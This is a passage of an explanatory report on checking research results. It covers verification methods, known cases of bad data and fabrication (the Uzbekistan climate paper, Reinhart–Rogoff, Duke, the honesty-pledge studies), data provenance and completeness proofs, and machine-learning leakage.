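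|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of training segments | Few segments contain detectable deviations | The producer committed before a random draw | 14.3% more computation for Su and colleagues; 1.5–2.3 times a retraining for Nguyen and colleagues |
| Dispute by bisection | The losing party made an error at an identified step | One honest party reruns everything; steps are deterministic | At least one full rerun, plus one step for the referee |
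| Error bounds for each operation | The disputed operation is within normal rounding | Open weights and a capable challenger; an honest majority for the tighter bounds | 0.3% more response time for Yao and colleagues, before any dispute |
| Statistical comparison | A batch of outputs fits the stated model and settings | A trusted copy of the model and a shared seed | None for the producer; one parallel pass for the checker |
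| Cryptographic proof | The output came from the exact whole-number computation | Standard cryptography | 41–50 times the original computation for Solberg |
| Attested hardware | Approved code ran on a protected chip | The manufacturer is trustworthy and the protection holds | Usually far below that of a proof; limited by memory |
| Certified run | A witness saw the program produce the result | The witness is honest and saw the whole run | The witness's time and equipment |

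The figures for resource use come from different tasks and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of which method uses the least. If a full rerun is feasible, it is usually better than any of these methods, because it checks every step and doesn't rely on a committee or a chip manufacturer.

The official may not need to verify the training. Her 4.2% figure depends on whether the job categories are right, however the producer obtained them. Once the producer has committed to the categories, she can draw a few hundred jobs at random and ask an experienced occupational coder to classify them independently. This would catch the nurses labelled as clerical workers, an error that a proof of the training run would miss.

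## Cases in which the code ran but the data were wrong

Published research contains data errors like the mislabelled nurses, and rerunning the code reproduces them. One recent paper came with working code and data, but its headline estimate turned out to depend heavily on faulty figures for Uzbekistan.

### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They estimated that climate change would leave global income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be. They put the loss in 2100 under high emissions at 62%, about three times previous estimates. The US government and the World Bank used the work in financial planning, according to a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *This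 climate study made a big error*.

"The economic commitment of climate change" (2024) came with a large package of data and code, with instructions for its use. The code evidently ran, since Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, used it to regenerate some of the paper's published curves before changing the analysis.

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the problem by removing one country at a time from the data. Most removals barely changed the projections, but removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. They then looked at the Uzbek figures, which showed the economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's growth over the past 40 years has ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%.

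PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995–1999. These were wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the series jumped where the two met. A small country could affect the results this much because regression minimises squared errors. A growth rate 90 points from the average adds as much to the sum of squares as 900 growth rates each 3 points away.

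The authors accept that the data were wrong but dispute how much this matters. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that straddled a change of data source, and added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate. Together, these changes only reduced the mid-century loss from 18.8% to 17.4%, and PIK says the new estimate is less sensitive to removing Uzbekistan. Hsiang objects that scientists shouldn't change the setup of an experiment to get the answer they want. The new control may well be an improvement, but the 17.4% figure reflects both it and the corrected data, so it doesn't show what the published method would have found with correct data.

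Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, criticised the paper's uncertainty estimate. Kotz and colleagues had split countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and treated the regions as independent. If a country's regional economies rise and fall together, 20 regions contain little more information than one. Schötz found that the part of growth the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. After he allowed for this, the date at which losses under high and low emissions become distinguishable moved from 2049 to beyond 2100.

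The revised analysis allows for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart, which widened the likely range of mid-century losses from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this didn't resolve the issue, because regions that share an economy are correlated however far apart they are. The authors answered that the correlations decayed with distance. Schötz's figures seem to support him: within a country, regions more than 1,000 km apart were as strongly correlated (0.66) as closer ones (0.65). But he calculated them from the original model, and the revised one might give different results.

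The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They said in a statement from PIK (2025) that they broadly agreed with the issues raised and that their changes were too substantial for a correction. They plan to submit a new version for peer review.

Earlier checks had missed the problem with the Uzbek data. One peer reviewer wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", but later approved the paper. In July 2024 *Nature* corrected rows of data that were in decimals instead of percentage points. The rest of the data may contain further errors. Hsiang's team said they had not systematically assessed it, according to Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto*.

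Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of attempts to attribute climate damage to particular emitters, alleges similar problems in a 2025 *Nature* paper that attributed $28 trillion in losses from extreme heat to 111 fossil fuel companies. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke describes reproducing the result with the paper's data and code. He then found that output in 14 Honduran regions appeared to jump by 76% to 395% in 2001, when the data source changed. Removing those 14 observations, out of more than 20,000, cut the total by a third. He also reports that the total rose to $43 trillion when he used Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, which should make no difference. Pielke published this in his own newsletter without peer review and invited the paper's authors to respond, so his findings are less secure than those about Uzbekistan.

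### Missing rows in a spreadsheet

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the paper to support austerity. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet.

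*Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff 2010) reported average annual growth of −0.1% in advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP. Recalculating the spreadsheet would have given the same figure every time, but the formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin 2013) put the correct average at 2.2%. The missing rows accounted for only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from the exclusion of some early postwar years for three countries and from the weighting. Each country counted equally, however many years of high debt it had, so a single year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, had as much influence as 19 years in Britain.

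Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but rejected the other criticisms. They said that data for the missing years had not been ready when they wrote the paper, and that they had deliberately weighted countries equally to stop a few heavily indebted ones from dominating. They also pointed out that their critics had found slower growth at high debt too. Herndon and colleagues found average growth of 2.2% for countries with debt above 90% of GDP and 3.2% for those with debt between 60% and 90%. That slowdown is much milder than a shrinking economy, and it doesn't show whether debt slows growth or slow growth leads to debt.

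The formula was plainly wrong, but economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting. Herndon needed the spreadsheet to discover the formula error and to work out how much the weighting mattered.

### Mislabelled samples at Duke

Duke University researchers never supplied a complete package for their chemotherapy study. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, had to spend a long time reconstructing the analysis from public data, partial files and published gene lists. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), they reported that some samples appeared more than once and that some gene lists were off by one row, so that each entry named the wrong gene. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, which could have led doctors to choose the drug least likely to work.

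If Duke had supplied the original files and code, a rerun would probably have reproduced many of the published results. Without that package, Baggerly and Coombes had to rebuild the analysis, and they noticed the errors when correctly labelled data didn't give the published answer.

Their findings didn't immediately end the clinical trials that used the predictors. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review, and ended them permanently in 2010, after *The Cancer Letter* reported that the lead researcher, Anil Potti, had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. The journal retracted the 2006 paper in 2011.

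### Fabricated records in the honesty studies

Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in 2012 that people are more honest if they sign a pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. One of their three studies used odometer readings reported by 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving 2,400 more miles, which suggested that they were less likely to understate their mileage.

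In 2020, the same authors and two others reported that they could not replicate the paper's laboratory results, and they posted the original data. They had noticed that the two groups in the insurance study differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, and suspected that randomisation had failed. A group of anonymous researchers then downloaded the file and found a more serious problem. Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published the finding in 2021.

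The blog describes four anomalies. First, customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Second, the new readings were no more likely than chance to end in 00 or 000, although people usually round large numbers when they write them down, as the older readings showed. Third, half of the older readings for customers' first cars were in one font and half in another, and the two halves were almost copies of each other. Each of the 22 customers with four cars in the first font had a "twin" in the second whose readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. Fourth, the readings in the second font weren't rounded either. Data Colada concluded that someone had duplicated records, altered the copies and produced the new mileages with a random-number generator.

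Averaging the posted mileages would still give roughly the published difference, so a rerun would have passed. The file doesn't show who fabricated the data. *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021) reports that Dan Ariely, the only author in contact with the insurer, agreed that the evidence of fabrication was conclusive and said that the company had collected, entered and merged the data. The journal has retracted the paper.

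The paper's first study, a laboratory experiment with 101 participants, appears to have a separate problem. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), another Data Colada post, identifies eight rows that were duplicated or out of order and showed an unusually large effect in the predicted direction. The posted Excel file contained a hidden record of the order in which Excel calculates its formulas, and this order doesn't change when someone moves a row. The record indicated that someone had moved several participants from one experimental group to another.

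Francesca Gino, the author who handled this study's data, sued Harvard, and the lawsuit has produced more evidence. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, summarises a report by Harvard's forensic expert. A research assistant sent Gino a file with 98 participants and none of the anomalies. Less than 22 hours after saving it, Gino emailed her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. Gino says the allegations of fabrication are false, and as of July 2026 the case had not gone to trial.

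The hidden record survived because the authors had posted the original spreadsheet. Well-organised packages often store data as plain text, and converting the spreadsheet to that format would have erased both this record and the fonts. Producers should therefore keep the files they received alongside the cleaned versions.

A third study shows how long suspect data can go unnoticed when only a few people have them. In 2006, Kyle Hyndman, then a doctoral student, received the spreadsheets needed to reproduce a well-known 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch on deadlines and procrastination. Two decades later, Hyndman and Alberto Bisin published *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, which did not find the original result in new participants. Data Colada then reported signs of tampering in the old spreadsheets. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found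 the evidence convincing and asked for a retraction, and the journal has since retracted the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) says that he cannot answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

### A paper with no data to inspect

In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that an AI tool, introduced in random order to 1,018 scientists at a large company, had increased the number of new materials they discovered by 44%. Two prominent MIT economists praised it. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the economists how the tool worked and questioned whether the laboratory could have achieved such gains.

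The economists took these concerns to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data and asked for the preprint's withdrawal. It cited student privacy in declining to give details, so outsiders can't tell exactly what was wrong. The public had no dataset to rerun or inspect. A package might have given critics something to examine, as in the insurance study, but a carefully invented dataset would also have reproduced the 44%. It would have been more useful to ask the company whether the experiment took place. (The section on checking where data came from discusses such confirmation.)

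### What sharing exposed and what a rerun would have missed

| Case | What outsiders had | Result of a rerun alone | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate costs | Public data and code | Pass | Removing one country at a time |
| Debt and growth | The authors' spreadsheet, on request | Pass | Reading the formulas |
| Chemotherapy predictors | Partial data and files | Not possible; probably a pass with the original files | Reconstructing the analysis |
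| Honesty pledge, insurance study | Posted data | Pass | Implausible patterns in the mileages |
| Honesty pledge, laboratory study | Posted data | Pass | Row order and Excel's hidden record |
| Deadlines | Spreadsheets sent privately | Pass | A failed replication, then inspection of the files |
| AI and materials | No public data | Not possible | An outsider's questions and MIT's review |

Rerunning the code alone probably would not have exposed any of these problems. Sharing helped in the first six cases, though missing parts made the work much harder at Duke. In each of these cases, someone looked at the data or changed the analysis, and most had a reason to be suspicious, such as an unusually large estimate or a failed replication.

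Some of these checks require little expertise. The official could ask for the job-training estimate with each training centre removed in turn. If removing one centre cut the estimate to 1%, while removing any other left it between 4.0% and 4.4%, she would know which payroll records to question. She could also look at the largest and smallest changes in earnings. Neither check would reliably catch carefully invented data or an error that affected every centre equally.

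These cases can't show how often working packages contain bad data, because people write about a case only after someone has found the error. Famous papers attract more scrutiny, and clumsy fabrication is easier to spot than skilful fabrication. The number of known cases also depends on how much work checking takes. Pielke predicts in another newsletter post that AI tools will make reruns so easy that researchers will uncover many more genuine errors and also make more false accusations. A rise in reported cases could then reflect more checking rather than less reliable research. Estimating a rate would require choosing papers at random and examining their data equally closely.

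## Checking where data came from and whether any are missing

The investigators in the previous section mostly found bad data by examining odd records, but they couldn't have examined records that someone had deleted. A checker who receives a data file therefore has four questions. Does she have the same bytes that the producer listed (integrity)? Who supplied them (authenticity)? What have people and programs done to them since (lineage)? Is any record that belongs in the data missing (completeness)?

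A hash checks only the data's integrity. Suppose the job-training study covered just six trainees, and the 4.2% was the average difference between each trainee's earnings and those of a matched person who didn't take part.

| Record | Difference in earnings | In the package |
|---|---|---|
| T-101 | +9.0% | Yes |
| T-102 | +5.0% | Yes |
| T-103 | −9.0% | No |
| T-104 | +1.0% | Yes |
| T-105 | +1.8% | Yes |
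| T-106 | −6.6% | No |

The average for all six rows is 0.2%. A producer who wants a better result deletes T-103 and T-106, hashes the remaining four rows and puts the hash in the package. The program prints 4.2, and the official's file matches the hash because the producer computed the hash after deleting the rows.

### Signatures, timestamps and asking the source

A manifest is a list of a package's files with a hash for each. If the payroll office signs the manifest with a secret digital key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact list. The official still has to check that the public key belongs to the payroll office, for example by getting it from the office rather than from the producer.

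A signature might have narrowed down who fabricated the mileages in the honesty study. If the insurer had signed the file it sent to the researchers, comparing that file with the posted one would have shown whether someone changed the mileages before or after the insurer sent them. But Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, warn that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed claims are true or that they include every relevant fact. Signatures also help only if somebody verifies them. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), 14 interviewees said they signed the software they built, but only four described rigorously verifying signatures on the source code before building it.

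If the source signed nothing, the checker can contact it directly, using contact details that didn't come from the producer. The company in the MIT preprint, for example, could have said whether the experiment took place. A company that refuses to share its data may still confirm the number of rows or a hash, neither of which reveals an individual record. If the producer won't name the source even in confidence, the checker has no good way to establish that the data is authentic.

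Timestamps can show that a file existed by a certain time. The producer sends a hash of the file to an independent service, which signs it together with the date. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, used four such timestamps to show that they had fixed the expected answers to a set of tests before they knew the exact test cases. They generated the cases from a public random number, and the last of the four timestamps preceded that number by 316 seconds. Another timestamp, recorded through the Bitcoin network, came after the random number, so it couldn't show this. Similarly, a timestamp on the job-training data protects against selective deletion only if it predates the estimate.

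### Recording what happened to the data

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a common vocabulary for lineage called *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes entities (such as files), activities (such as merging two files) and the agents responsible for them (such as people, organisations or programs). A PROV record for the job-training study might show that a merge program used the payroll file and generated the analysis table.

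A record of where data came from is only an assertion. W3C doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another, and it points out that a process can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a program may open the payroll file but produce its output without using the file's contents.

RO-Crate is a format for bundling research files with a machine-readable description of them. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) outlines an extension for recording individual workflow runs, which Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023) take up in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*. The 2021 plan requires only the inputs and outputs of the whole run; more detailed traces are optional. A basic record would show that the payroll file went in and the analysis table came out, but not which step removed 50 people.

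In-toto, a framework for securing software production, adds cryptographic evidence for each step. *SoK* (2024), a review of software supply-chain security, explains that whoever performs a step signs a statement describing it and identifying the files involved by hash. A separate document, the layout, lists the steps that should occur. If the file that leaves the cleaning step has a different hash from the one that enters the estimation step, it changed in between. In-toto doesn't connect the signing keys to named people. It also doesn't detect when the cleaning program drops unfavourable rows, because the statement will correctly describe the shortened file.

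*Kettle* (2026) uses attested hardware to link a compiled program to its source code and the tools that built it, so a checker who trusts the chip doesn't have to rebuild the program. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose similar records for AI agents. Their design links each new version of the code to the sessions in which agents edited it, including the prompts and tool calls. The record's signature exposes any edit to the record but can't stop someone from deleting it. Kainan and Hershman describe the system's components but don't report on its use.

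Some databases change daily, so a producer may be unable to say exactly which data she used unless she keeps a copy. Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, recommend keeping the query instead. The database records when each change took effect. When a researcher selects some data, the database stores the query, the time and a hash of the result. Anyone with access can later rerun the query on the data as they stood at that time and compare the hashes. The query must return the rows in a fixed order, since a different order would change the hash.

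A stored query also shows how the researcher chose the data. If the payroll office's query selected everyone who enrolled between January and June "and is currently employed", a reader could see that it left out trainees who had lost their jobs. An exported table would not show this. Reproducing the result depends on the database's custodian, who has to keep old versions of the data and be willing to rerun the query. If the custodian lawfully deletes some records, the old result may be unrecoverable.

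### Comparing the data with an outside count

A checker can't confirm from the package alone that no records are missing, because a producer who removes records can also adjust everything in the package that refers to them. The checker needs an outside reference that somebody recorded before the result was known, and the simplest is a count of the records.

Suppose the training scheme published its enrolment register, with 1,240 names, before the study began. The payroll file in the package has 1,251 rows. The cleaning program removes 37 duplicates, which leaves 1,214 people, then 52 people over the study's age limit and 22 with no recorded earnings before the scheme. The analysis table has 1,140 people, so the package accounts for every row that it started with. The gap appears only when the official starts from the register:

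| Stage | Change | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment register | | 1,240 |
| Enrolled but not in the payroll file | −26 | 1,214 |
| Over the age limit | −52 | 1,162 |
| No earnings recorded before the scheme | −22 | 1,140 |

The 26 missing people are only 2% of those who enrolled, but they could matter a great deal. Assume that they all otherwise qualified for the study. If they had no earnings at all, their difference from their matches would be −100%, and the average would fall from 4.2% to

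(1,140 × 4.2 − 26 × 100) / 1,166 ≈ 1.9%

That is the worst case, but the result would fall just below the official's 4.0% threshold even if the 26 earned only 5% less than their matches. So she should find out what happened to the 26 before relying on the estimate.

She should also compare names or identification numbers, because a producer could replace 20 unfavourable records with altered copies of favourable ones without changing the total. Counts for each training centre would help her locate a problem. The same check works for tests of AI models. If a results file has only 460 answers to a 500-question test, the producer may have reported a subset without disclosing it.

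This kind of reconciliation requires both raw data and cleaning code, and most of the packages that Brodeur and colleagues graded lacked at least one. Without both, an outsider can compare the first and last counts but can't trace where people dropped out of the data.

Sequential record numbers are a simpler but weaker reference. In the six-trainee example, the official would notice that T-103 is missing between T-102 and T-104. She wouldn't notice that T-106, the last record, is missing unless the payroll office told her how many numbers it had issued. The producer could also hide a gap by renumbering the rows. Some gaps have legitimate causes, such as a cancelled application, so the office should keep a list of the numbers it withdrew.

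### Proving that no matching record is missing

A hash can help show that data is complete if the data's custodian computes it before the producer can delete anything. If the payroll office had published a hash of all six rows when it sent them, the four-row file would not have matched. The producer could still exclude people for good reasons, but she would have to supply the full file and make the exclusions in her code, where others could see them.

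If the full file is confidential, the custodian can publish the root of a Merkle tree, as in the commitments to training checkpoints. The producer can then prove that each of her four rows comes from the committed file, but not that the file contained only those four.

To rule out omissions, the custodian can sort the records and sign each one together with its neighbours. *EVeCA* (2024), a system for querying blockchain data, gives the example of a request for every value from 5 to 8, for which the correct answer is 6, 7 and 8. If the database returned only 6 and 8, the signatures would reveal the omission, because they show that 7 lies between them. Suppose the nearest values outside the range are 4 and 10. The database returns these too, and the signatures show that 4 is next to 6 and 8 is next to 10, which proves that nothing is missing at either end.

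Boundary records can expose data that the checker isn't allowed to see. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018), a survey of these methods, describes one solution, putting fictitious entries at the two ends. A similar proof can establish that a single record doesn't exist by showing that nothing lies between its nearest neighbours. In *Overlay Indexes* (2019), checking the proof for one record took about a tenth of a millisecond.

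These proofs show that an answer contains every matching record in the committed database, but they can't show that the database was complete when the custodian committed to it. *EVeCA* therefore adds a round of challenges that is likely to detect providers with incomplete data, rather than treating a digest (a hash that summarises the data) as reliable just because the service provider uploaded it.

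A result that combines several tables may be incomplete if any of them lacks relevant data. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) gives a method for inferring whether the result is complete from statements about which parts of each table are complete. For example, the register might be complete for the northern district and the payroll file complete for everyone who works there. A list of northern trainees and their earnings is then guaranteed to be complete for those who work in the north, but not for those who commute to another district. The guarantee depends on the statements being correct, and somebody who knows the tables has to make them.

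### A package that passed its checks and omitted earlier evidence

Tiltack and colleagues propose a protocol for deciding whether an AI-assisted claim is ready to publish. Their evidence package illustrates the difference between integrity, meaning that files are unchanged, and completeness, meaning that none are missing. The package lists 2,951 files with their hashes. The team unpacked it into a new software environment on the same computer and ran it, which took about 16 minutes. All six stages finished without a reported failure, and all 2,951 files were unchanged afterwards.

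Three of the stages reran the original tests, while the other three only reanalysed stored records of earlier work. The package also excluded restricted material from earlier stages of the project, including three deposits that had once been public, and the team did not rerun any of it. Readers couldn't detect these omissions from the manifest, because it lists only the files in the package.

Tiltack and colleagues disclose the exclusions and say that the missing observations can't support claims of independent reproducibility. They also note that one of the checking programs is a compiled file, and that they haven't shown that it came from the accompanying source code. A build attestation like Kettle's is designed to show this. The package is now in a public archive, so other people can run it themselves, but they can't inspect the restricted deposits.

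In a small experiment on omissions from the same paper, the team built a publication system from in-toto and other existing tools and gave it a claim that required a particular computer run. The system published the claim when the record of the run was missing, when the whole field for runs was missing, and when a different run took its place. A rule requiring a properly formatted, non-empty list of runs stopped the two omissions but accepted the wrong run. The system rejected all three only when it compared the run's identity with a requirement that the producer couldn't change. These results support Waks and Glocker's proposal to fix a list of the expected runs before execution, but they don't show how often such failures occur, because the team chose the cases after reading the code.

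### Checking data that must stay private

The payroll office may be unable to show the official its records. Several arrangements allow some checking without releasing the data, but each requires trusting someone or something else.

| Arrangement | What the checker can establish | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research facility | An approved person reran the code on the real data | That person and the custodian's file |
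| Hardware enclave | Approved code produced the result | The chip, the machine and the owner's file |
| Synthetic data | The code runs and does what the report describes | Whoever runs it on the real data |
| Proof about hidden data | The result follows from the committed database | Whoever compared that database with the real records |

Synthetic data are artificial records with the same columns as the real ones and roughly similar patterns. A programmer can use them to test the cleaning and estimation code, for example by adding a duplicate trainee and checking whether the program removes it. Running the program on synthetic data won't produce 4.2, though, so the payroll office still has to run it on the real file and report the result.

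*PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) describes a system for proofs about hidden data. In one example, a hospital publishes a cryptographic commitment to its patient database. When a research institute sends a query, the hospital returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the committed data. But the hospital could have committed to a false database, so the system relies on a mutually trusted auditor to read the raw records, judge whether they are authentic and confirm that they match the commitment.

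*VerfGraph* (2026) applies a similar method to graph databases, which store links between records, and its guarantees also cover only the committed data. One of them is called "completeness", which in cryptography means that an honest party can produce a proof the checker will accept, not that no records are missing. If the job-training producer deleted T-103 and T-106 before making the commitment, she could still produce a valid proof of the 4.2%, and the official couldn't even look for gaps in the numbering.

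Private data also make it easier to try many analyses and report only the best. To address this, Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues (2019), in *STAR*, have the data's owner encrypt them in a form that still allows calculations. Researchers can run four common types of statistical test on the encrypted data, but a group of institutions has to decrypt each result together. The group records every test in a public log, so readers can see how many were run. *STAR* assumes that the owner doesn't collude with the researchers, because the owner has the unencrypted data and could tell them in advance which tests will succeed.

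### False answers and faulty instruments

The payroll office could sign its file, log every change and prove that no row is missing, and the file would still be wrong if employers had misreported wages. These records can't show that a survey respondent told the truth or that a sensor gave the right reading, because they begin when somebody enters a value, and the error may have occurred before that.

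Such errors distort the comparison most when they affect the two groups differently. If the scheme moved people out of cash work and into jobs with a payslip, their recorded earnings would rise even if their true earnings stayed the same. The official could detect this only with a separate measurement, such as confidential interviews in which a random sample of trainees and their matches report all their earnings, including cash.

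## Audits of data leakage and software bugs that reproduce faithfully

A program that contains a mistake can give a wrong answer even when its data are accurate and complete. Rerunning the program *f* repeats the mistake, so coding errors like those Brodeur and colleagues found can go undetected in a journal's own rerun.

Leakage is a mistake of this kind that affects predictive models. Researchers normally test such a model on records left out of its training, so that the score indicates how well it would do on new cases. Leakage gives the model information it would not have in real use, which usually makes the score too high. Suppose the official also wants to predict which applicants will drop out of the job-training scheme. An AI model builds a program that is right 90% of the time in testing, and one of its inputs is the number of sessions each person attended. Nobody knows that number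 when a person applies, so the program will do much worse in practice, even though the package will still print 90% on every rerun.

### A low error rate from random data

The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, demonstrates leakage with data that contain nothing to predict. There are 50 samples, half in each of two classes, with 5,000 measurements per sample. All the measurements are random numbers unrelated to the class, so any classifier will be wrong about half the time on new samples. An analyst proceeds as follows:

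1. Using all 50 samples, she picks the 100 measurements most strongly correlated with the class.
2. She divides the samples into groups, trains a classifier on all but one group using only those 100 measurements, and tests it on the remaining group.
3. She repeats step 2 until every group has served as the test group, then averages the error rates.

Steps 2 and 3 are called cross-validation, a standard way to estimate accuracy. Here they give an error rate of about 3%, when the true rate is 50%.

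The mistake is in step 1. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random measurement and the class has a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 measurements, the top 100 will have correlations of at least about 0.33, positive or negative, by chance. These chance patterns extend to the test samples because the analyst used those samples to choose the measurements. If the analyst repeats the selection in every round using only the training samples, the error rate returns to about 50%.

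Statistics courses still warn against this. Slides from the University of Michigan use the same 50 samples and 5,000 predictors. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes an analyst who picks the 20 most significant of 1,000 gene measurements before cross-validating on the same 200 people. *A Case Study* illustrates the temptation with a researcher who had 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors and wanted 80% accuracy, but had reached just under 60% after a broad search.

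### Types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted leakage into eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The examples below come from that article and from a list of affected research they maintain on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. A feature is one of a model's inputs.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
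|---|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher tests the model on its own training data | All 15 papers in a review of research on family relations |
| Preprocessing on all the data | The researcher fills in missing values or adds copies of rare cases before separating the test data | A study of civil war that filled in missing values in the training and test data together |
| Feature selection on all the data | The test data influence which features the model uses | 23 of 41 papers in a genomics review |
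| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test data | A toxicology study |
| Illegitimate features | A feature gives away the outcome | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data that are later than the test data | 11 of 58 papers in a software engineering review |
| Dependent samples | Related records are in both sets | Predicting gene mutations in "new" patients who also appear in the training data |
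| Sampling bias | The test data leave out cases that the claim covers | An autism study that excluded borderline cases |

A program can find some of these leaks by comparing files, but whether a feature is legitimate depends on what people will know when they use the model. Attendance would be a legitimate predictor if the official wanted to identify likely dropouts halfway through the course. Kapoor and Narayanan also count sampling bias as leakage because it too creates misleading correlations and inflates accuracy. Earlier classifications did not include it.

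They propose that researchers complete a 21-question "model info sheet" that asks them to argue that the test data are separate, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the claim is about. The sheet would be a useful addition to a package. A false answer could reassure a reader, but it is a specific statement that a critic can challenge and that anyone with the code and data can check.

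### Leakage in research on civil war

To see how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies that predict civil war from factors such as national income and poverty. They found 124 papers and narrowed these to 12 that focused on prediction, used separate test data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models predict much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight.

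One of the four filled in missing values for the training and test data together. If this procedure uses the outcome column, the filled-in values can contain information about whether a war broke out. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case with a war a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so the packages made the discovery possible, even though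 rerunning them alone would not have revealed the errors.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. One had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and its model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

### Counts of affected papers

Citations of this research give different totals because the count of papers with leakage has changed. The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), reported 329 papers in 17 fields, and the published article reported 294 in 17 fields. The latest total, on the Princeton University page, is 648 papers in 30 fields as of Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2024 update. Some later work still uses the preprint's figure, including *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026).

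The drop from 329 to 294 probably reflects a recount. The preprint included all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer security review, while the later list includes only 16 of the radiology papers and 22 of the security papers.

None of these totals shows how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found errors, and the share of papers affected in those reviews ranges from 15% to 100%. They consider their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* went undiscovered until the paper had more than 600 citations, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

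Samsonau describes a more recent audit of brain imaging, in which van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) examined the MRI studies in a meta-analysis and found that 45% used procedures consistent with leakage. Korkmaz (2026) says in *bioLeak* that these practices were common enough to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses in psychiatric imaging. Procedures consistent with leakage don't prove that it occurred, and the 45% figure doesn't measure how much any study's accuracy was inflated.

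### Which types inflate results most

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much leakage inflates AUC by running a correct analysis and a leaky one on each of 2,047 binary classification datasets. Both analyses used the same data split and random seed, so any difference in AUC came from the leakage.

| Source of leakage | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data before dividing them | No more than 0.005 |
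| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing among model configurations by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Including copies of test records in the training data | Above 0.07 in extreme cases |
| Ignoring dates when dividing data that change over time | 0.023 |

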